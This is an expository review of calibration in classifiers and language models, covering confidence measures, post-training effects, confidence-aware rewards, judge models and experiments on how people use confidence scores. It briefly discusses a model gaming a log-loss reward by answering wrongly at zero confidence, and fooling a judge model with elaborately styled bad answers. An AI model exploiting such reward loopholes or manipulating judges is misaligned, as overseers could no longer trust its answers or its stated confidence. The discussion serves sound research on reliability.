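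Researchers have also asked how much calibration matters when an office can send doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. In one comparison, one network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the other's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.009 lower. The more accurate network was cheaper to use at every review rate up to 70%. Real costs are more complicated, but differences in ECE this small are a poor reason to give up accuracy.

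In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021. Underconfidence is the safer fault for a reviewer, since at a fixed confidence threshold it sends too many cases to review instead of too few.

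The newer networks also seemed to handle shift better. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Minderer and colleagues had already warned that such a result can be misleading. Shift tends to make networks more confident than they should be, so an initially underconfident network will become well calibrated before it becomes overconfident. They had seen this in a family of networks trained with label smoothing, and the apparent improvement disappeared after temperature scaling.

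Hekler and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For one of the newer networks, EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE on the most severely damaged images by 0.034 compared with no correction. The scaling had presumably removed the underconfidence that was offsetting the effect of the damage. An office that expects its data to change might therefore do better to leave some underconfidence uncorrected.

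The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted older and newer networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. When Hekler's team damaged the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every network, including the newer ones. They think the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast numbers of similar photographs, and few hospitals have comparable collections of medical images.

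### Text classifiers

Before large language models, the usual text classifier was an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, which developers train on a large body of text and then fine-tune on labelled examples. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Desai and Durrett that found these encoders well calibrated after fine-tuning. Measurements from 2026 mostly agree, though the figures vary with the task.

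RoBERTa had an ECE between 0.002 and 0.033 across four kinds of writing when detecting machine-written text, according to *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026). On the harder task of recognizing emotions, encoders in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) had an average ECE of about 0.05 on the kind of text they were trained for and about 0.06 on other kinds, so the shift made calibration only slightly worse. For tasks where a text can have several labels, *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) found BERT-based classifiers better calibrated than the other types it compared.

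*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes BERT classifiers that look for inconsistencies in radiologists' reports. Those with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03 without any recalibration, while the smallest, with four layers, was the worst calibrated at 0.165. But the deeper networks gave at least 80% of their scores within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If only reports with confidence below 0.90 went to a person, that person would see at most a fifth of them, and any error among the rest would be a confident failure, even with a low ECE.

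## Language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without training on the task. The user puts the text, the instructions and the labels into a prompt, and the model writes a label. To do so, it computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In that sense it is still a classifier, but its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, only a few of which are labels.

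### Ways to get a confidence

The most direct measure of a language model's confidence in a label is the probability it gives that label. Suppose a prompt asks for "A" if a letter is a complaint and "B" if it isn't, and the model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20. The other 0.20 is spread over tokens that aren't labels. Dividing 0.60 by 0.80, the total for the two labels, gives a confidence of 75% in "A".

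Label probabilities require no extra computation, but they often cluster at or near 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A reviewer can't use these probabilities to decide which of the outputs tied at 1.0 to check first.

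Label probabilities are also harder to interpret when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning usually settles on an answer, so the label that follows gets a high probability even if the reasoning was bad. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the answer tokens had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. Yet its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.72, the best of the seven methods compared, so a reviewer could still have used it to rank answers for review.

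A user can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This is possible even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the number is itself generated text and may not reflect the chance that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in the ordinary way, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than ranking its answers at random. Stronger models can do much better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 for the probabilities that GPT-6 stated on three judging tasks.

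Self-assessment combines the two ideas. The model receives its own answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is true or false, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "true" relative to "false".

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers match. This takes several times as much computing and misses errors the model makes consistently. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked three models questions about company filings and sampled eight more answers to each. Even when all eight agreed with the original answer, that answer was wrong 15–23% of the time, depending on the model.

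A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text, rather than its output. To train one, an engineer collects answers that people or software have marked right or wrong, records the activations behind each, and fits a formula that predicts the mark. Wang's probes average the activations over all the tokens of an answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, and apply logistic regression. A probe can detect signs of error that don't appear in the output, but it needs marked answers and direct access to the network, which companies that sell models over the internet don't normally give.

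### What post-training does to calibration

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the optimizer adjusts the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers use example answers, human preferences and rewards for solving problems to turn the model into a useful assistant.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why. If a model gives too much total probability to the responses it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down a little, and the rest up to match, would lower the log loss. A well-trained model shouldn't have this fault, because optimization would already have made such a simple improvement. The argument covers calibration at only one division between likely and unlikely responses, which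 is a weaker condition than a low ECE.

Image classifiers and language models are both trained to minimize log loss, but older image classifiers became badly overconfident. This is probably because they saw the same images hundreds of times and could keep lowering the loss by growing more certain of examples they had memorized. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so it can't lower the loss much this way.

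OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can undo this calibration. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model's probabilities for the choices A, B, C and D closely matched how often each choice was right. After post-training, the match was much worse. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the report doesn't identify which step of post-training caused this.

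*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: one pretrained, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained further with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The first two were better calibrated than the third. They had been trained to minimize log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, while the third version's additional training did not minimize it. This result fits the theory, but it comes from only one family of models.

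Rewards for right answers have a similar problem, as *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out. Take a case where label A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%. If the model chooses A with probability $q$ and earns 1 point for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the model toward complete confidence in a label that is wrong 40% of the time.

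### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models makes the problem worse. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer when unsure, and developers who want to lead the rankings will prefer the one that guesses. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

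Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would score −0.6 on average, so declining is better, while one with an 80% chance would score +0.2.

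The argument about incentives is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from testing. It also applies less directly to a classifier with a review threshold, which always outputs a label and whose low confidence serves as "I don't know". If a test counts only correct labels, the developers of such a classifier have no reason to care about its confidence scores.

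### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence counts. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.1 loses only 0.01.

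Damani and colleagues prove that the model can't increase its average reward by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0 to avoid the penalty. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, which gives an average reward of $p^2$, so the most probable answer always has the highest average reward. Log loss would not guarantee this. If it were the penalty, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would get a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. The wrong answer would get the higher average reward until the honest one had about a 65% chance of being right.

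They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that many were hard or impossible to answer with certainty.

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
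| Six other tests, ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration on the training task became excellent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The results on unfamiliar tests matter more to an office with its own documents. On those tests, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and separation was only moderate, with an AUROC of 0.68.

Other researchers have tried variations on this idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes the model directly on a Brier score for the confidence values it might write, instead of using a reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state a confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and rewards accuracy in both. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) builds on Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets and works out mathematically which confidence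 rewards a model can't exploit.

A model that outputs label probabilities can be trained with the same incentive without stating a number. *Narrow Decision Models* describes one such scheme. The model picks a label at random according to its own probabilities, and the reward is 1 if the label is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that label. In the 60–40 case above, if the model gives A a probability of 0.9, its average reward is $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$ when it picks A and $0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3$ when it picks B, so training moves probability from A to B. At 0.6 both rewards average zero, and training no longer favors either label. The scheme comes from an open imitation of JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. TypeSafe, the company behind JEV, says it trains the model for calibrated decisions but has not published the details.

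### JEV as a judge

Li and colleagues tested JEV on judging the output of other models, a task that developers increasingly give to language models. In most of the tests, the judge sees two responses to the same request and labels one as better. The researchers used 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of fairly ordinary comparisons, and 350 from JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work through mathematics, code or logic to find the right answer. They compared JEV's label probabilities with the probabilities that GPT-6 and other models stated.

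| | JEV, RewardBench | GPT-6, RewardBench | JEV, JudgeBench | GPT-6, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs: share wrong | 7.5% | 7.5% | 21.4% | 6.9% |
| Errors: share with confidence of 0.9 or more | 21% | 41% | 12% | 25% |
| Outputs with confidence of 0.9 or more: share wrong | 2.1% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.0% |

A smaller share of JEV's errors were confident on both collections. On RewardBench this was a clear advantage, since the two models made about the same number of errors. On JudgeBench, however, JEV made more errors overall, and more confident ones: 9 of its 75 errors were confident (12%), compared with 6 of GPT-6's 24 (25%). JEV reached a confidence of 0.9 on only 138 of the 350 pairs, so an office that accepted everything above that threshold would have accepted far fewer outputs from JEV than from GPT-6 and still let through more errors.

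JEV's confidence was less useful when the worse of two responses was written in a more elaborate style. In another collection, RM-Bench, the better and worse responses to a request each come in several styles, from plain to elaborate. When both responses had the same style, JEV's AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.84. When the worse response was more elaborate, the AUROC fell to 0.76, and 7.9% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.9 or more were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better response was more elaborate. Someone could therefore make a bad answer more likely to get past such a judge by writing it more elaborately.

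The worst result came from 200 general responses that the judge had to check for false statements without any reference text. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of them, barely better than chance, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, so no confidence threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4 did little better, agreeing on 56.0% with an average confidence of 0.96.

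Recalibration didn't carry over well to new cases either. Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each task on a small set of labelled cases, as few as 32 for JudgeBench. When applied to new cases, these temperatures improved JEV's log loss on one task and worsened it on two. A general-purpose classifier needs recalibration for each task, and a few dozen labels may not be enough.

They also reversed the order of the two responses, which shouldn't affect the label. JEV changed its label on 95 of the 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, but its original confidence was 0.9 or more on only 3 of those 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was 0.9 or more on 52% of the pairs where it changed its label. An office can run this check on any model without knowing the correct labels.

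In a test on 1,610 new pairs, Li and colleagues sent the cases where JEV's confidence was below 0.90 to GPT-6. These made up 31.5% of the cases and contained 85% of JEV's errors. The final labels were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for every case. This is good evidence that JEV's confidence can pick out cases for a second opinion. Li and colleagues left human review for later work, and these results don't show how well it would perform, since a person would correct different errors from the ones GPT-6 corrected.

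### Finding confident errors in financial answers

Wang's study examines errors that the usual confidence measures miss. It tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, mainly on FinQA, where the model must calculate a figure, such as a growth rate, from a company filing. The outputs are numbers rather than labels from a list, but each is still right or wrong.

When all eight samples agreed with the original answer, the best single output measure (a token probability or a self-assessment) had an AUROC of only 0.55–0.62 for finding errors, while the probe reached 0.70–0.77. The gap was widest where the model had found the right figures in the filing but miscalculated the result or got the sign wrong, mistakes that a model can repeat fluently every time. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached 0.63, so some of the probe's success came from surface features of the text.

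Wang then simulated an office that can review only 20% of the answers. The table shows the share of errors the reviewer would see using each measure. "Combined" is a classifier trained on both the self-assessment and the token probabilities. Confident errors are wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed.

| | Self-assessment | Combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all errors | 37% | 38% | 45% |
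| Qwen3-8B, confident errors | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all errors | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident errors | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all errors | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B, confident errors | 22% | 22% | 33% |

In every 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B, about 300 are wrong. A reviewer checking 200 answers would see about 111 of those errors if the answers were selected by self-assessment, and about 135 if they were selected by the probe. The probe requires almost no extra computing, but about 165 errors would remain even if the reviewer corrected every error seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe found more of the confident errors than the combined measure did, but no more errors in total, because Llama's answers were less often unanimous and its output already contained useful signs of error.

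Probes also depend heavily on the task. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on a second set of financial questions, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below the AUROC from the model's own output. The models were small by current standards and did not use a built-in reasoning mode, so how much a probe would add to a much larger model is unknown.

### Combining uncertainty measures in legal cases

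Since each measure can miss something, Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, combined several and tested them on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of these, the court had found that a state violated the human rights convention. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, but the paper openly reports what didn't work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and gave a probability of a violation, both for the whole case and for each paragraph. The combined system merged the paragraph scores with formulas for accumulating evidence. A final step, conformal prediction, used labelled cases to determine which labels were still plausible for each new case. The software decided cases with only one plausible label and sent those with two to a person.

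With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined system sent 87% of its errors to review, compared with 68% when using the model's own whole-case probability. But it decided only 21.5% of the cases automatically, compared with 50.6%. The results for GPT-5.5 were almost the same. The following figures restate the Opus results per 1,000 cases.

| | Model alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided automatically | 506 | 215 |
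| Errors before review | about 232 | about 351 |
| Errors sent to review | about 159 | about 304 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 73 | 47 |
| Error rate among automatic decisions | 14% | 22% |

The combined system lets fewer errors through than the model alone, mainly because it decides so few cases without review. It makes more errors before review, and the decisions that aren't reviewed are less reliable. An office could do better by using the model alone and sending another 291 randomly chosen cases to review. The human workload would be the same, and about 31 errors would go unreviewed instead of 47.

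Part of the trouble was that the formula for merging evidence assumed the 90% violation rate of the training cases, so it counted any paragraph score below 0.90 as evidence against a violation. In one case that ended in a violation, the nine paragraph scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 and averaged 0.79, but the formula combined them into a probability of 0.12. In an earlier version of the system, the merging formulas raised ECE for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.16 to 0.46 and improved neither model's AUROC.

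Saka's tuned version dropped the most harmful formula, recalibrated the scores and set a separate threshold for each label. On a set of 1,000 cases, it decided 14% automatically, and 96.8% of those decisions were right. But about 90% of the cases were violations, so always answering "violation" would have been right about 90% of the time. In 46% of the trials, the tuned version exceeded its guaranteed error limit on the rarer cases without a violation.

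## Experiments on people who see a model's confidence

A confidence score that separates right outputs from wrong ones helps a reviewer only if the reviewer gives it the right weight. Researchers have tested how people respond to confidence by showing them a model's outputs and varying the confidence. Usually, a participant answers a question alone, sees the model's answer and its confidence, and then gives a final answer. Researchers compare the participant's two answers to see whether the advice helped and to detect overreliance (accepting a wrong output) and underreliance (rejecting a right one).

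### Using the score without gaining from it

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they worked through 40 more, choosing each time between their own prediction and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half the workers saw the model's confidence in a sentence saying how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's accuracy.

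Participants who didn't see the model's confidence chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw it chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%. The same pattern appeared when the prediction was hidden and participants had to decide whether to hand over a case based only on the model's confidence. People used the score, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who never saw it.

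The likely reason is that the participants had nothing better to replace the model's doubtful predictions with. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. If all you know is the model's confidence, the best policy is then to accept every prediction, and using the confidence score can't improve on that policy. At high confidence, people and the model mostly agreed already, so extra trust changed few answers.

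Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that their model didn't use a person's marital status, the most useful of the eight facts. This didn't significantly change how often they relied on the model. But the advantage was small, because the model without that fact was 83% accurate in ordinary testing, compared with 84% for the full model. The experiment also had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the confidence score.

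### Confidence that is 10 points too high or too low

Zhang and colleagues' confidence scores were accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested JEV) tested inaccurate ones at the National University of Singapore in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). Participants had to say whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people working alone got right 65% of the time. A scripted AI system was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42 people, but the average confidence it displayed was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of the group's average.

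Most participants did not notice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident. After ten practice photographs, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI described it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognized that it was underconfident. Nobody had told them which answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. All three groups rated their trust in the AI about the same.

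In a second experiment with 126 new people, the researchers told participants at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. With the overconfident AI, overreliance fell from 41% to 32%, but underreliance rose from 73% to 80%.

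The underreliance rate of 73% may be less alarming than it sounds, because it seems to include photographs on which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change. The published rates are consistent with each other if overreliance is a share of the 9 photographs in the main task that the AI got wrong, and underreliance is a share of the 21 it got right. On that reading, the average participant changed answers as follows.

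| Average confidence shown | Changes to a right AI answer | Changes to a wrong AI answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 5.7 | 2.5 | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 7.2 points |
| 60%, with warning and feedback | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told it was calibrated, with feedback | 5.7 | 2.6 | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with warning and feedback | 4.1 | 2.8 | 8.0 points |

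The overconfident AI led people to accept about one more wrong answer than the calibrated AI did, and no more right ones. The warning and feedback removed most of that harm, but also led participants to accept about 1.5 fewer right answers. Accuracy rose 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants who were warned about the overconfidence gave lower ratings to the AI's predictions as well as to its confidence, although its accuracy had not changed. They could have corrected for the overconfidence by subtracting 10 points from each score. Li and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to calibrate the confidence before anyone sees it.

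The results don't quite isolate calibration, however. If people follow higher numbers more often, those who saw the overconfident AI should have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and they didn't. The design fixed only the average confidence, so the scores might have separated right answers from wrong ones better in one group than in another, which could explain some of the difference.

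### A larger gap that mostly reflects separation

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five answer choices each. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. After a first attempt, participants saw scripted advice that was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, with the system's confidence labelled in Italian as high, moderate or slight.

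The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, 8 had calibrated advice, 7 had miscalibrated advice, and 5 had advice with the middle confidence label. After seeing the advice, participants improved by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated advice and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated advice.

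This comparison tests separation more than calibration. If "highly confident" means 90%, a calibrated model should be wrong on one in ten of the outputs with that label, but the calibrated puzzles included no such errors. Every right answer in that set had higher confidence than every wrong one (an AUROC of 1), and the miscalibrated set reversed this order (an AUROC of 0). Recalibration normally keeps outputs in the same order of confidence, so it could not turn one set into the other. The 20-point gain is therefore a poor estimate of what an office would gain by recalibrating its classifier.

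Every participant also saw both kinds of advice mixed together, so the high and low labels were almost uninformative overall. The labels matched whether the advice was right or wrong on 8 puzzles and were misleading on 7. Participants couldn't know this, and they followed the labels. Fregosi and colleagues calculated a ratio that rises as people who began with a wrong answer reject right advice more often. This ratio was 0.53 with the high label and 5.96 with the low one. A similar ratio for accepting wrong advice after a right first answer was 0.46 with the high label and 0.14 with the low one.

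That is good evidence that a few words about confidence can change people's minds, and that inaccurate words change them in the wrong direction. The size of the effect is less certain because all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Participants rated the calibrated advice slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). The researchers suggest that people sensed the mismatch in the other cases, but a different mix of puzzles and labels could explain such a small difference equally well.

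### Overstated confidence that improved decisions

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that people became more accurate when the advice they saw was shown with exaggerated confidence. Participants answered two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, a person's income and whether an internet comment was sarcastic. They moved a pointer along a scale to show both their choice and how sure they were. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The advice was the average response of earlier participants, used as a stand-in for a model. It was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

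In the first round of data, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to a piece of advice at all, and another to predict how far the person would then move. These gave them a simulated participant on which to test different ways of displaying the same advice. If $A$ is the logit of the original advice, they displayed

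$$g(A) = \sigma\bigl(\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. A larger $\alpha$ makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ raises its minimum. With both set to 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and nothing is displayed below 73%. The recommended answer never changes. An optimizer chose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that gave the simulated participant the lowest log loss, and the result was strongly overconfident, especially for advice that had been close to 50%.

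Real participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated advice. In the United States, the exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. In a British sample of 50 people per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings, 1.7 for cities, and 5.2 overall.

This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' experiment, but the advice here was much more accurate relative to the people receiving it. On paintings and cities, it was right about 89% of the time, while US participants working alone had been right about 67% of the time. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in about 80% of disagreements, so almost anything that persuaded people to follow it would help. In the Singapore experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%. Under the same assumption, the AI would be right in only about 56% of disagreements where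 one of them was right, so pushing people toward its answer would do nearly as much harm as good.

In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the benefit of exaggerating the model's confidence also depended on how accurate its advice was. Exaggeration raised the simulated participant's accuracy by 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate, by 1.9 points at 79% and by 0.7 at 75%. The researchers say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts. They also didn't tell participants which answers were right, so participants couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated.

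Exaggerating a model's confidence also causes a problem when the person's job is to catch errors. It raises average performance by persuading people to accept more outputs, some of which will be wrong. If reviewers accept nearly every output, the results will be much the same as with no review.

### Correcting for how people perceive probabilities

One reason exaggeration might help is that people react less strongly to high probabilities than they should. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tests a correction based on prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability is

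$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}},$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger distortion. With $\gamma = 0.71$, a value that earlier researchers had estimated for people in the United States, a stated 10% feels like about 17% and a stated 90% like about 79%.

The correction runs this formula backwards. If a recalibrated model gives rain a 79% chance, the display should say 90%, because 90% feels like 79%. The formula has no simple inverse, so the paper uses an approximation:

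$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

The approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average, but is less accurate for high probabilities. For a recalibrated 90%, the exact inverse is about 97%, while the approximation gives 99.8%. Above about 91%, the approximation slightly exceeds 100%, so a real display would need to cap it.

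The researchers trained neural networks to forecast rain in Australia and loan repayment. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the repayment forecast. Different groups saw the original or recalibrated probabilities, with or without the prospect-theory correction. After each case, participants learned the outcome.

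Recalibration alone hardly changed the correlation between participants' ratings and the forecasts. Adding the correction to the recalibrated forecasts raised that correlation significantly in both experiments, while correcting the original probabilities raised it significantly only for rain. Participants reported about the same trust in the model with all four kinds of forecast.

The small effect of recalibration isn't surprising, since the original probabilities were off by only 6 to 9 points on average and recalibration mostly preserves their order. Correlation is also a poor measure of how useful calibration is. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50% will cancel whether the forecast is 90% or the accurate 70%, but the difference could matter a great deal to someone arranging a wedding.

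A higher correlation shows that people's actions followed the displayed numbers more closely, but not that their decisions improved, since following bad numbers would lead to bad decisions. The correction also makes the numbers more extreme, and that alone may encourage people to use the ends of the five-point scale. Extreme numbers aren't the whole explanation, though, because a group with the same kind of numbers but random outcomes had a lower correlation. The loan experiment paid bonuses and charged penalties based on whether people approved the right loans, so comparing the groups' earnings would test whether the correction improved decisions more directly than the correlation does.

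An office would also have to keep both the original and the corrected numbers. Software should apply its review threshold to the originals, because the corrected ones are deliberately uncalibrated. A reviewer who learned to take the corrected numbers on the display literally would be overconfident.

### After a run of confident failures

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) examined how confident failures affect trust in later outputs. Participants saw 60 questions with an AI system's answer and confidence, judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and learned the result immediately. The questions were about invented facts, such as a painting discovered in a hidden vault, so participants couldn't know the answers and had to rely mainly on the confidence.

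In the control group, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.96. The paper calls them calibrated, but they weren't, because an answer at 60% confidence was always right. The best strategy was to call an answer right whenever its confidence was at least 45%, which would succeed about 91% of the time. Participants averaged 89% without being told this rule, so ordinary people can learn to use a confidence score very well if it separates right from wrong and they get prompt feedback.

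Another group saw the same kind of answers, except that the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and had a confidence of 70% or more. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and made correct judgments 78% of the time. The five misleading answers may account for part of the gap in correct judgments, so it is useful to look at earnings after question 15, which exclude them. The AI had gone back to its earlier behavior by then, but this group's earnings grew by 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

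A third group saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets fell less, but their later earnings were almost as low, at 4.2 cents per question. Underconfidence may therefore reduce earnings even when it damages trust less.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident failures.

| Confident failures in a row | Later earnings per question | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
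|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 4.0 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
| 7 | 3.7 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 2.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

More than 20 questions after the last failure, people were still betting less, although the figures are uneven. Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. When the failures were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind and about 0.5 cents on the other.

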